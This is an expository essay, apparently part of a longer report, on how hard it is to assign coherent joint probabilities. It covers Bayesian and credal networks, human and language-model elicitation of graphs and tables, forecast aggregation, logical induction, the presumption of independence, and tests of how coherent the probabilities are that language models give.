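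The first of two important exceptions concerns the numbers in the tables. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) proved that the difficulty of approximation depends on conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. For networks without them, they found a fast randomised method that keeps the relative error small. Huggins explains that this condition limits the ratio by which a claim's parents can change its probability. In the storm network that ratio is at most 8, as when the probability of the power cut rises from 0.05 to 0.4. Logical relationships between claims violate the condition, because they make some conditional probabilities exactly 0.

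The other exception is a network with a small treewidth, for which exact inference is fast. The standard exact method removes the open variables one at a time, and each removal creates a new table over all the variables that shared a table with the one removed. The treewidth is one less than the largest number of variables that this method must handle together in any step, if it removes variables in the best possible order. The storm network has a treewidth of 1. For a hundred true-or-false claims and a treewidth of 3, about a hundred tables of at most 16 entries are enough. All known exact methods take time exponential in the treewidth, according to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014).

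A network with few arrows can still have a large treewidth. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that randomly generated problems stop having bounded treewidth while they are still sparse. Choosing a different kind of graph is unlikely to help. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) argues that, under certain assumptions, no family of graphs with ever-growing treewidth allows fast exact inference for all possible tables.

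Finding the most probable complete description of the world is hard too. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves this for the general case, even when the number of table entries grows only linearly with the number of variables. So a person with a compact, coherent network could quickly calculate the probability of any full description but still have no practical way to find the most probable one.

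### Which graph is right?

Five variables allow 29,281 different graphs without loops, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Data can rule out many of them but often can't single one out. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that if two variables depend on each other, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well. In the storm network, we could draw the arrow from the tree to the storm instead. With the right table, which happens to contain the same 0.6 and 0.1, the new network gives every combination of the five claims the same probability as the original network does.

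That ambiguity doesn't affect the joint probability, but it matters for predicting the effects of an action, since removing the tree won't prevent the storm. The more serious problem for joint probabilities is that people disagree about which claims are connected at all. Srivastava and colleagues describe a graph of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease that five experts helped to build. Their individual graphs differed substantially, and the final version kept an arrow if at least two experts had drawn it. An arrow could therefore be missing because four experts saw no direct connection, even though the fifth did, and the network would treat the majority's view as certain.

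### Networks built by people

BARD is a system for building Bayesian networks from human judgment, developed with funding from the US intelligence community. It combines these networks with the Delphi method, in which members of a group give their views anonymously, see what the others think, and revise (Nicholson and Korb, *BARD*, 2020). Group members choose variables, draw arrows between them, fill in the probability tables and explore the results before writing a report.

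In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested the whole system on problems designed to catch common mistakes. One problem involved "explaining away". If rain or a sprinkler could have made a lawn wet, a wet lawn makes both more likely, but learning that it rained should make the sprinkler less likely again. Another involved two pieces of evidence with a shared source of error, which people tend to treat as independent. The researchers assigned 256 people either to teams using BARD or to work alone with ordinary office software and some training in pen-and-paper methods.

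| Problem | Points available | Individuals | BARD teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Explaining away, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Dependent evidence, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

Across the three problems, the teams' advantage was between 1.4 and 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, which is very large for a reasoning aid. Some of this advantage must come from comparing teams with individuals. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* reports an earlier experiment in which people used the software alone, and their advantage over a control group was 0.8 standard deviations.

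But the problems stated all the probabilities people needed. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which combines the numbers correctly if the user enters the right ones. Their results are strong evidence that networks help people combine probabilities, even with only a couple of hours of training, but much weaker evidence about whether people can supply the probabilities or would have thought of the storm.

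### Networks built by language models

Language models are trained on text about far more subjects than any panel of experts knows, so researchers have tried using them to draw the graphs. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 the names and descriptions of the variables in published networks, with no data, and asked for all the arrows at once. They counted the arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the published graph, ignoring directions that data could never determine.

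| Network | Arrows in published graph | Average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 0 |
| Child (heart disease in newborns) | 25 | 21.6 |
| Insurance | 52 | 35.6 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 41.8 |
| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 76.8 |

A graph with no arrows makes one error for each arrow it misses. Compared with that baseline, o3 did well on Insurance, gained little on Alarm, and did worse than the empty graph on Hailfinder. On Alarm, Gemini 2.5 Pro made only 14.2 errors, but the older GPT-4o made 32.0, fewer than the more advanced o3-pro's 44.8. When a model used data from 250 cases to refine its graph for Child, the errors fell to 12.6. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so today's may do better.

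The perfect score on Asia is probably due partly to memorization, because the network dates from 1988 and appears in many textbooks. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4 could complete Asia's graph perfectly from the network's name and a list of its variables. They therefore collected graphs from papers published after the models' training data ended. A language-model method had an F1 score of 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on the new Alzheimer's graph. F1 combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that the model proposes. Combining the model's graph with data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

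Memory seems to explain less of the results on larger networks. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano could recite the Asia network almost perfectly but little or nothing of the other networks tested. *DMCD* (2026), which uses a language model to draft a graph and statistics to revise it, found no sign that memorised graphs drove its results. Another test for memorisation replaces the variables' names with unrelated words, such as animals or colours. In *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025), this cut one method's score from 0.94 to 0.62. But renaming also removes the meanings that a model or a person would use to work out what causes what, so the drop can't show how much of the original score came from memory.

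Filling in the conditional probability tables is a separate task. Nafar, Venable and colleagues gave language models the correct graphs of eighty published networks and asked for every conditional probability (*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, 2025). The models that weren't specialised for reasoning came closer to the published distributions than tables that gave every outcome equal probability. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are built to reason at length, did worse than their ordinary counterparts. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) concludes that larger models make better estimates but that extra reasoning doesn't always help.

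Beating equal probabilities is a low bar, but the estimates become more useful with a little data. Nafar and colleagues treat a model's probability *q* as if it came from *α* imaginary cases and add the real ones:

new estimate = (*αq* + cases where the claim is true) / (*α* + all cases)

If the model's estimate is 0.2, *α* is 10, and the claim is true in one of three real cases, the combined estimate is (2 + 1) / 13 ≈ 0.23. Three real cases combined with GPT-4o's estimates gave more accurate networks than thirty real cases alone. The team also predicted an outcome in nine datasets. With ten cases per dataset, adding the model's estimates raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 in networks whose graphs came from the full data. With all the data, adding them made almost no difference (0.71 and 0.72).

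Such a procedure can easily look more rigorous than it is. Rahul and Chowdhury asked a panel of simulated people, all played by language models, for the 99 numbers in a network about whether customers would consult a practitioner of traditional Indian medicine. They dropped the extreme answers, averaged the rest, generated artificial data from the resulting network, and used the data to refine its tables. The last step can't add information about real customers, because the data come from the same estimates. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026), which tests how well language models estimate the strength of causal effects, warns against using their estimates in real clinical decisions.

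### Claims that overlap

All these tests begin with a fixed list of variables. Ordinary prose doesn't come with one, and its claims often overlap in meaning. "The storm was severe", "the wind was very strong" and "the weather was terrible" all report nearly the same fact. The simplest network, called naive Bayes, makes a hypothesis the only parent of every piece of evidence, so it treats the pieces as independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the match is off, and each sentence is four times as likely if it is off as if it is on. Starting from even odds, naive Bayes gives odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. If the sentences all report one fact, the correct odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80.

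Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ANCHOR* when they used language models to list considerations for and against an outcome. With a short list, the system often found nothing that matched the situation. Longer lists covered more situations, but their considerations overlapped more. ANCHOR therefore groups similar considerations, removes redundant ones, and uses a language model to propose latent variables that explain why some of the rest go together. It then averages the estimates from a naive Bayes model and a network with these latent variables.

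The test was to judge which of two facts supported an outcome more strongly, or whether they supported it equally. ANCHOR scored 0.61 for agreement with people's judgments, compared with 0.53 for an earlier system that used naive Bayes alone and 0.33 for guessing. In a separate run, removing the grouping lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.40. Adding the latent-variable network to naive Bayes raised the score from 0.51 to 0.60 with the larger of two language models, but only from 0.56 to 0.57 with the smaller one. These scores measure whether people agree with the order of the probabilities, so even a score of 1 wouldn't show that the probabilities were right.

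A language model's own probabilities don't solve the problem either, because they describe which word is likely to come next, not the explicitly defined variables of a network. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that no existing method translates one into the other while preserving what coherent inference requires. The experiment with eighty networks supports this, since tables filled in from the probabilities of words such as "True" were worse than tables of random numbers.

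### Intervals instead of single numbers

People who are unsure of a probability can give a range. A credal network has the same kind of graph as a Bayesian network, but its tables contain sets of possible probabilities, often intervals. *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* (2013) defines such a network as representing a set of joint distributions instead of one. The answer to a question is then the lowest and highest value that any distribution in the set gives. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) cites work arguing that experts find it easier to provide imprecise numbers.

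Suppose our forecaster remembers the storm but is unsure of the numbers. The probability of a storm is between 0.15 and 0.25. If there is a storm, the probability is 0.5 to 0.7 that the tree comes down, 0.3 to 0.5 that the power fails, and 0.7 to 0.9 that the match is off. If the tree is down, the probability that the bus is late is 0.85 to 0.95. The probability that all five claims are true is then between 0.013 and 0.075, so the upper end is almost six times the lower.

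This ratio grows with every claim. If each of a hundred factors lies between 0.85 and 0.95, a narrower range than most people could honestly give, the highest joint probability is about 68,000 times the lowest. The range of a posterior can stay much narrower, because strong evidence outweighs small doubts about the tables. If, without a storm, the power fails with a probability of 0.03 to 0.07 and the match is cancelled with a probability of 0.05 to 0.15, then both events together give the storm a posterior between 0.78 and 0.99.

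Calculations are also harder in a credal network than in an ordinary Bayesian network. When no two variables are connected by more than one path, exact inference in a Bayesian network is fast as long as the tables are small, but finding the exact bounds in a credal network of the same shape can be NP-hard, even if each variable has only three states. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* reports a fast method for approximating the bounds as closely as desired under one standard definition of independence, if the treewidth and the number of states are both limited.

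Intervals don't protect a forecaster who has left out an arrow or a common cause. Suppose the forecaster who never thought of the storm widens each of the four probabilities by 0.05 in both directions. The joint probability for the tree, the power, the match and the bus then lies between 0.0017 and 0.012, but the correct answer is 0.035, almost three times the upper limit. To be safe, the forecaster would have to stop assuming independence, which leaves only the Boole-Fréchet bounds, 0 and 0.12.

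## What can a reasoner with limited time do instead?

The methods described so far require many numbers, a correct graph or a lot of calculation. The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought such demands ruled out reasoning with probabilities in most cases. His book *Change in view* (1986, reprinted in part in 2008) treats explicit belief as all-or-nothing, partly because keeping track of degrees of belief would lead to a "combinatorial explosion".

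Suppose someone wants to know whether the football match is off, and might hear about any of ten relevant things, such as a flooded pitch or a sick referee. Each of the ten can be true or false, which makes 1,024 combinations. To be ready for any of them, the person needs a probability for the match being off together with each combination, and about a thousand more probabilities for every other claim they might want to update.

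Harman proposed simpler rules. As Feldman (1989) summarises them in a review of Harman's book, people should add a belief only if they are interested in whether it is true, drop one only if they positively think their reasons for it are bad, and change their beliefs as little as possible. Harman suggested that one belief is stronger than another when it would be harder to give up.

*Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?* (Staffel 2013) gives a good counterexample to that last idea. If 19 of the first 20 marbles drawn from a jar are black, you might give a probability of 0.95 to the last of two million draws being black. If 900,000 of the first million are black, you would give it 0.9. Drawing twenty red marbles in a row next would greatly lower the first probability but hardly change the second, even though the second started lower.

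Staffel argues that people can avoid this explosion by working out conditional probabilities when they need them. If four horses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 of winning and the favourite drops out, a person can calculate the second horse's new probability as 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 without having stored it in advance. People may also use shortcuts, and much of their thinking is unconscious and can handle more information than conscious calculation can.

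This solves the storage problem but doesn't guarantee coherence. In the horse example, exactly one horse wins, so the four numbers determine the answer. But in another of Staffel's examples, a racing fan gives a driver a 0.8 probability of finishing second, then lowers it to 0.05 after hearing that the driver must slow down to save fuel. The fan gets the new number from general knowledge of racing, and nothing guarantees that numbers produced this way on different occasions could all come from one probability table.

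### Checking is hard too

People could assign probabilities freely and check them for coherence afterwards. For a list of logical formulas with probabilities, computer scientists call this check probabilistic satisfiability. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that it is NP-complete, even when no formula involves more than two basic claims. The check for marginal and pairwise probabilities is also NP-complete.

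Their proof uses the problem of colouring a graph with three colours, which is equivalent to scheduling exams over three days. Suppose a school holds every exam on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and no student may have two exams on the same day. A parent who knows only these rules gives each exam a probability of 1/3 for each day, and gives 0 to any clash. These probabilities are coherent if there are three exams and every two of them share a student. With four such exams they are incoherent, because at most one exam can be on Monday but the four probabilities for Monday add up to 4/3.

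For a hundred exams, the parent's probabilities are coherent exactly when a timetable without clashes exists. If they are coherent, any row of the table with a positive probability is such a timetable. Conversely, if such a timetable exists, moving Monday's exams to Tuesday, Tuesday's to Wednesday and Wednesday's to Monday gives a second, and doing it again gives a third. Giving each a probability of 1/3 matches all the parent's numbers. A fast way to check coherence would therefore also be a fast way to solve the timetable problem, which is NP-complete.

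Coherence is much easier to demonstrate once someone has found a suitable table. Georgakopoulos and his co-authors show that if a list of *m* probabilities is coherent, some matching table has at most *m* + 1 rows with nonzero probability. For twenty claims with all their marginal and pairwise probabilities, that is at most 211 rows out of about a million. Finding those rows is hard, but a fast method exists when each formula involves at most two claims and the links between claims form no loops.

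The requirement to be certain of every logical truth is also hard to meet with limited time. Before calculating the billionth decimal digit of pi, it seems sensible to assign a probability of 0.1 to the digit being 7, but if the truths of arithmetic count as logical truths, the requirement allows only 0 or 1.

Elizabeth Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled*, a critical notice of Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020), questions Staffel's defence of this demand. Staffel suggests that the evidence supports a probability of 1 for every logical truth, but that a student without a proof forms an opinion rationally by giving 0.5, not 1. Jackson replies that evidence would then support conclusions a person could never reach, even with unlimited time.

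### Getting closer to coherence

In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel argues that people who can't be perfectly coherent should still try to get close. Every improvement in coherence helps, as it does in learning a language, whereas a job applicant gets no benefit from being the second-best candidate.

This requires a measure of incoherence, and a natural one is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. For the forecaster who gave 0.7 to rain, 0.8 to a wet road and 0.2 to both, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. The squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.03. Switching to the coherent forecast improves the Brier score by at least 0.03 in every outcome, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement.

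Going halfway, to 0.65, 0.75 and 0.25, guarantees an improvement of 0.0225, three quarters of the maximum. It also halves the sure loss in the Dutch book, from $0.30 to $0.15. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek credits Staffel with showing that there is always some partial move that brings both benefits, though Konek thinks the argument needs a small change.

The guarantee covers only some of the moves that reduce incoherence. A forecaster could switch to 0.1 for all three claims, which is coherent, but if it rained and the road is wet, their penalty would rise from 0.77 to 2.43. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) raises the further problem that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person more or less coherent, depending on what they happen to observe.

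Working on coherence also leaves less time for gathering evidence. David Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence*, an article for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, that beyond a certain point, changes that make judgments more accurate often make them less coherent. A forecaster can be coherent with almost no effort by giving 0.5 to every claim and treating them all as independent. One who looks up good records for each claim separately will probably end up incoherent, but their forecasts will be far more useful.

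### Repairing thousands of forecasts

The nearest coherent forecast is also useful for combining many people's opinions. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed it as the "coherent approximation principle", which pools everyone's probabilities and finds the coherent set with the smallest total squared change. Hess and Levine later suggested it both for this purpose and for individuals who find that their own probabilities are incoherent.

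Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* with an example of three people who judge two claims and their conjunction.

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Second claim | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

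Alice's and Bob's probabilities are coherent, but Chris thinks the two claims are more likely to be true together than the second is to be true at all, and this makes the averages incoherent too. Two of the averages in the paper are wrong, so the table gives corrected ones. The repair changes the last two averages until they are equal.

Averaging can fail even when everyone is coherent, if some people skip questions. In another example, Alice judges only the two single claims and gives the second 0.20, Bob gives 0.60 to the first and 0.40 to both being true, and Chris gives 0 to the second and to both being true. The averages are 0.10 for the second claim and 0.20 for both being true, which is incoherent because two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* identifies two conditions for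 simple averaging, that every expert is coherent and that every expert answers every question.

The exact repair is NP-hard in general, and Osherson and Vardi's approximate method needed many hours for a panel of reasonable size. Predd and his co-authors' method is orders of magnitude faster because it works on small groups of related forecasts, such as two claims and their conjunction. It moves one group to its nearest coherent values, then the next, and keeps cycling through them. This works because people rarely forecast events that combine more than about three claims, so each group needs only a small table.

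The method suits someone with little time because they can stop the program at any point. No step moves the forecasts further from any fully coherent set, and the eventual outcomes, written as ones and zeros, are such a set. So whatever happens, each step improves the total Brier score or leaves it unchanged. However, making every group coherent doesn't make the whole list coherent. The forecasts for the four exams, for example, are coherent in any group of three but not all together.

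In several of Osherson and Vardi's experiments, repair made real forecasts more accurate. Some improvement was to be expected, because the nearest coherent set is more accurate than the incoherent original in every outcome. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni, Poor and Osherson, 2011), a much larger study, used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to people who seemed more credible made the repaired forecasts significantly more accurate than treating everyone equally, and took about as long to compute. This gain is more informative than the earlier one because no theorem guarantees it, so it is evidence that the weights favored better forecasters.

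Another way to choose the weights is to measure how coherent each person's own answers are. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites recent work in which both this weighting and the repair helped.

None of this supplies missing information about how the claims depend on each other. The repair doesn't change a list of single probabilities, because any such list is coherent. If people also estimate probabilities for some pairs and triples of claims, the repair reconciles those numbers but doesn't determine the joint probability of all the claims.

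### A market in unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a standard for reasoners who discover logical truths gradually, rather than requiring certainty about them from the start. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls the approach a "partial solution".

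*Logical Induction* describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price each day is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. A separate process keeps proving theorems. A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares each day. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every pattern of truths and falsehoods that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader that a computer can run efficiently can exploit it.

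Suppose that each day a market prices a share in the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7, always at $0.20. If about a tenth of these digits are sevens, a trader who keeps selling small amounts will make about ten cents per share. The profit grows without limit as the digits become known, so a market that meets the criterion can't keep that price. It also can't forever price two statements at $0.70 and $0.80 and their conjunction at $0.20, because a trader could make a sure $0.30 every day.

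The proof that such markets exist gives a method for setting the prices. For any single trader, there are prices at which that trader chooses not to trade. The method lists all the efficient traders and combines their trades into one "supertrader", adding more traders each day. It then sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has no profitable trade. A computer can do this in principle, but far too slowly for practical use.

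Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every statement converges and that the limits are coherent. The limit is 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every disprovable one. Prices also come to reflect patterns before the proofs are found. If a fast program generates an endless list of theorems, the price of each theorem on the day it is listed gets close to 1 as the list goes on, even if proving the theorems takes much longer.

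However, the criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers and the market would still meet the criterion, because a finite number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited profits. A computer also can't work out in general how long to wait for good prices. If it could, it could calculate the limits of the prices and use them to build a complete and consistent list of arithmetical truths and falsehoods, which a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

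The result shows that a computable reasoner can become coherent without knowing all of logic in advance. But a person who needs a probability soon still has to choose a default for claims whose connections they haven't worked out.

### Three defaults on one example

Three of the claims in the storm example are that the tree is down (0.20), the power is out (0.12) and the match is off (0.24). The correct probability that all three are true is 0.039. To estimate it, the forecaster who never thought of the storm could treat the claims as independent until there is a reason not to, choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, or give only the lowest and highest possible values.

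Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the rows of the table:

entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

The maximum-entropy method picks the table with the highest entropy among those that match the known probabilities. The idea is to add as little information as possible beyond what one knows.

| What the forecaster knows | Presume independence | Maximum entropy | Bounds |
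|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims only | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0 to 0.12 |
| Also that tree and power have 0.052 together | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 to 0.052 |
| Also that tree and match have 0.104, and power and match 0.068 | no agreed rule | 0.040 | 0 to 0.052 |

Given only the single probabilities, maximum entropy gives the same answer as independence, which is too low by a factor of nearly seven. Given the probabilities of all three pairs, it comes very close to the correct answer, even though the forecaster hasn't thought of the storm. It does worse on the four-sided die, where it gives 1/8 for both versions and the correct answers are 0 and 1/4.

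Maximum entropy gives answers that depend on how one lists the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about the match and lists "on" and "off" gives 1/2 to its being off, but listing "on", "off because of the weather" and "off for another reason" raises this to 2/3. The calculation also becomes difficult for large bundles. For twenty claims whose pairwise probabilities are known, the method multiplies 210 factors to get each row, but scaling the rows so that they add up to 1 can mean adding more than a million of them together. And if the known probabilities are incoherent, no table matches them, so the method has none to choose from.

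The bounds are correct if the known probabilities are, and they are enough for someone who only needs to know whether the joint probability is below, say, 0.15. But even when the probability of every pair is known, the bounds are 0 and 0.052. A reasoner can't use them to rank two long descriptions if both ranges start at zero.

In the last row, the independence default no longer gives a clear instruction. One natural idea is to start with the product of the three marginals and multiply it by a correction for each pair. Tree and power occur together 2.17 times as often as independence predicts, tree and match also 2.17 times, and power and match 2.36 times. The result is

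0.20 × 0.12 × 0.24 × 2.17 × 2.17 × 2.36 ≈ 0.064

This can't be right, because tree and power together have a probability of only 0.052. The three corrections all reflect the same storm, so multiplying them counts the storm more than once.

### Independence until shown otherwise

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a general rule for such cases. They work at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research non-profit, but their main examples come from mathematics. They say that if we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we should multiply them to estimate the probability that both are true, and revise the estimate if we later notice a connection.

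Their leading example estimates the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. It follows a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. A number near *x* is prime with probability about 1/ln *x*. Treating "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent gives each pair a probability of about 1/(ln *x*)². Summing these probabilities for every *x* up to a million gives a prediction of about 6,250 pairs.

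But the two claims are related. If *x* is a prime above 2, then *x* + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Independence gives a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that 3 divides neither number, but the correct figure is 1/3, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime requires a smaller correction. All the corrections together multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, which raises it to about 8,250. The actual number of pairs below a million is 8,169.

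The same reasoning can fail completely if someone misses a connection. It predicts with probability 1 that *x* and *x* + 1 are both prime for infinitely many values of *x*. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues stress that the stated probability accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the reasoner overlooked something.

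This makes the default safer for primes than for descriptions of the world. Mathematicians have looked hard for further connections between twin primes and would be very surprised to find a large one. A reader of a long description can usually expect its claims to have common causes, even ones the reader can't name. Tao's post gives a second rule for known connections, which is to treat the claims as independent *given* whatever connects them. For the fallen tree and the power cut, that means including the storm in the network.

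Where the default assumption of independence works, it can do things that sampling can't. Christiano and his co-authors discuss circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through steps such as "and" and "or". Someone testing random inputs would need about 2²⁵⁶ of them to distinguish an output that is true with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one with probability 2⁻⁵¹². Multiplying probabilities through the circuit can sometimes distinguish the two almost at once. But this method can also give a poor answer, because it treats every step as independent. In one small circuit where two "and" steps share an input, it gives 0.47 instead of the correct 0.25.

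"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" sets out the goal of building a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it would always give an estimate, even before seeing any arguments. The estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and estimates should stay within any bounds the arguments prove. Repeating an argument or adding an irrelevant one should not change the estimate. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate for their product should be the product of their estimates. When the paper came out in 2022, its authors knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted.

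They think the main obstacle is the problem in the last row of the table, combining partial information about dependence coherently. Their best attempt uses the arguments to determine which correlations to track, but it often gives "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Logical induction doesn't solve this problem, because a market of that kind would give weight to arguments like the one about twin primes only after they had repeatedly led to good predictions.

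The authors have some evidence that such arguments are widely available. They took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they cannot easily rule out bias in which arguments they find convincing.

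Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose a hundred unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate is 0 for each, and so 0 for their sum. If fifty are +1 and fifty are −1, the default estimate of the sum is exactly right. But someone who proves only the fifty positive values moves the estimate to 50, even though every proof is correct. An estimator would need some way to account for how people chose the arguments, or they could move its estimate almost anywhere.

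In 2024 Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues proposed a further requirement, that the arguments behind an estimate should never be enough to predict its error. They also considered a weaker goal, that the errors average to zero over a class of problems, but found obstacles to achieving even this in two test cases.

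## How coherent are the probabilities that language models give?

Language models can answer thousands of questions an hour on almost any subject, so they could supply probabilities for a long list of claims. "The model's probability for a sentence" can mean either the probability that the model would write the sentence or the model's estimate of the probability that the sentence is true.

### Likely to be written, likely to be true

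A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities of a text's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. These text probabilities are coherent because they come from a single distribution, but that distribution is over texts, not over ways the world could be.

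If a model gives the words of an accurate account a typical probability of 0.2 each, a hundred-word account has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Adding another hundred words of undisputed fact lowers this to 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but hardly makes the account less likely to be true. Repeating a claim in different words also makes the text far less probable, without changing the joint probability of its claims. The false claim "we only use ten percent of our brains" is short and familiar, so it is a much more probable text than a careful correction. A prior based on these text probabilities would favour popular myths over accurate textbooks.

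The problem remains even when the texts are equally long. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green. This is probably because people seldom bother to write that a banana is yellow. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared impossible sentences with merely unlikely ones. Under some conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance, giving a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer".

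Training a model to answer questions changes the probabilities it gives but does not fix them. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who has to name the result of the next toss should always say heads, because that guess is right most often. Wagner and Abend point out that a model trained to answer correctly should therefore give the word "heads" a probability close to 1, even if it has learned the coin's exact bias.

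The probability a model gives to an event is also spread over many possible wordings, such as "heads", "it landed on heads" and "probably heads", so one can't look it up from a single text. One can add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing, but it isn't clear where "probably heads" belongs, and a longer answer may describe several events at once. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) adds that the probability of an answer's first token may not match the answer the model would go on to write, and that labels such as "A" or "True" have biases of their own.

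LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, which proposes a system trained to judge whether statements are true, draws the same distinction between the two numbers. Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound method is to ask the model to state a probability in its answer, unless someone trains a separate estimator. A stated probability is at least about whether the claim is true. But the way a model produces it doesn't guarantee that it is consistent with the model's other answers, so researchers have to test for that.

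### The early result

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics and society. For each pair, the models estimated the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other.

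Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. Two of them are

Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B)

All four models showed the pattern that earlier experiments had found in people. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs, like Z₁, averaged close to zero. Sums with one extra plus sign, like Z₃, came out too high, and sums with two extra came out higher still.

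Answers that lean towards 0.5 produce this pattern. In the football Saturday example, the correct probabilities are 0.30 for rain, 0.34 for a wet road, 0.27 for both, 0.37 for either, and 0.07 for a wet road without rain. Moving each a tenth of the way towards 0.5 gives 0.320, 0.356, 0.293, 0.383 and 0.113. Z₁ is still zero because the distortions cancel, but Z₃ is now 0.05. A model can therefore pass a test like Z₁ even if all its answers are distorted.

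The larger models' sums deviated less from zero, but no model was fully coherent. When Zhu and Griffiths asked the same question five times, the models' answers varied most near the middle of the scale, as people's do. They suggest that training a model to predict the next word makes it work like the Bayesian sampler, the model of human judgment in which people adjust for having imagined only a few examples. But they acknowledge that their results don't distinguish this explanation from the rival theory that people misread their examples. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would also show the same pattern in the sums, so that pattern is little evidence of how the models arrive at their answers.

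### Betting against a model's own answers

Checks like these are useful because they don't require knowing what happened. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 0.6 chance of winning an election in 2035, we can already tell that the forecast is wrong, because the probabilities add up to more than 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2023 paper by Fluri and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 failed even simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

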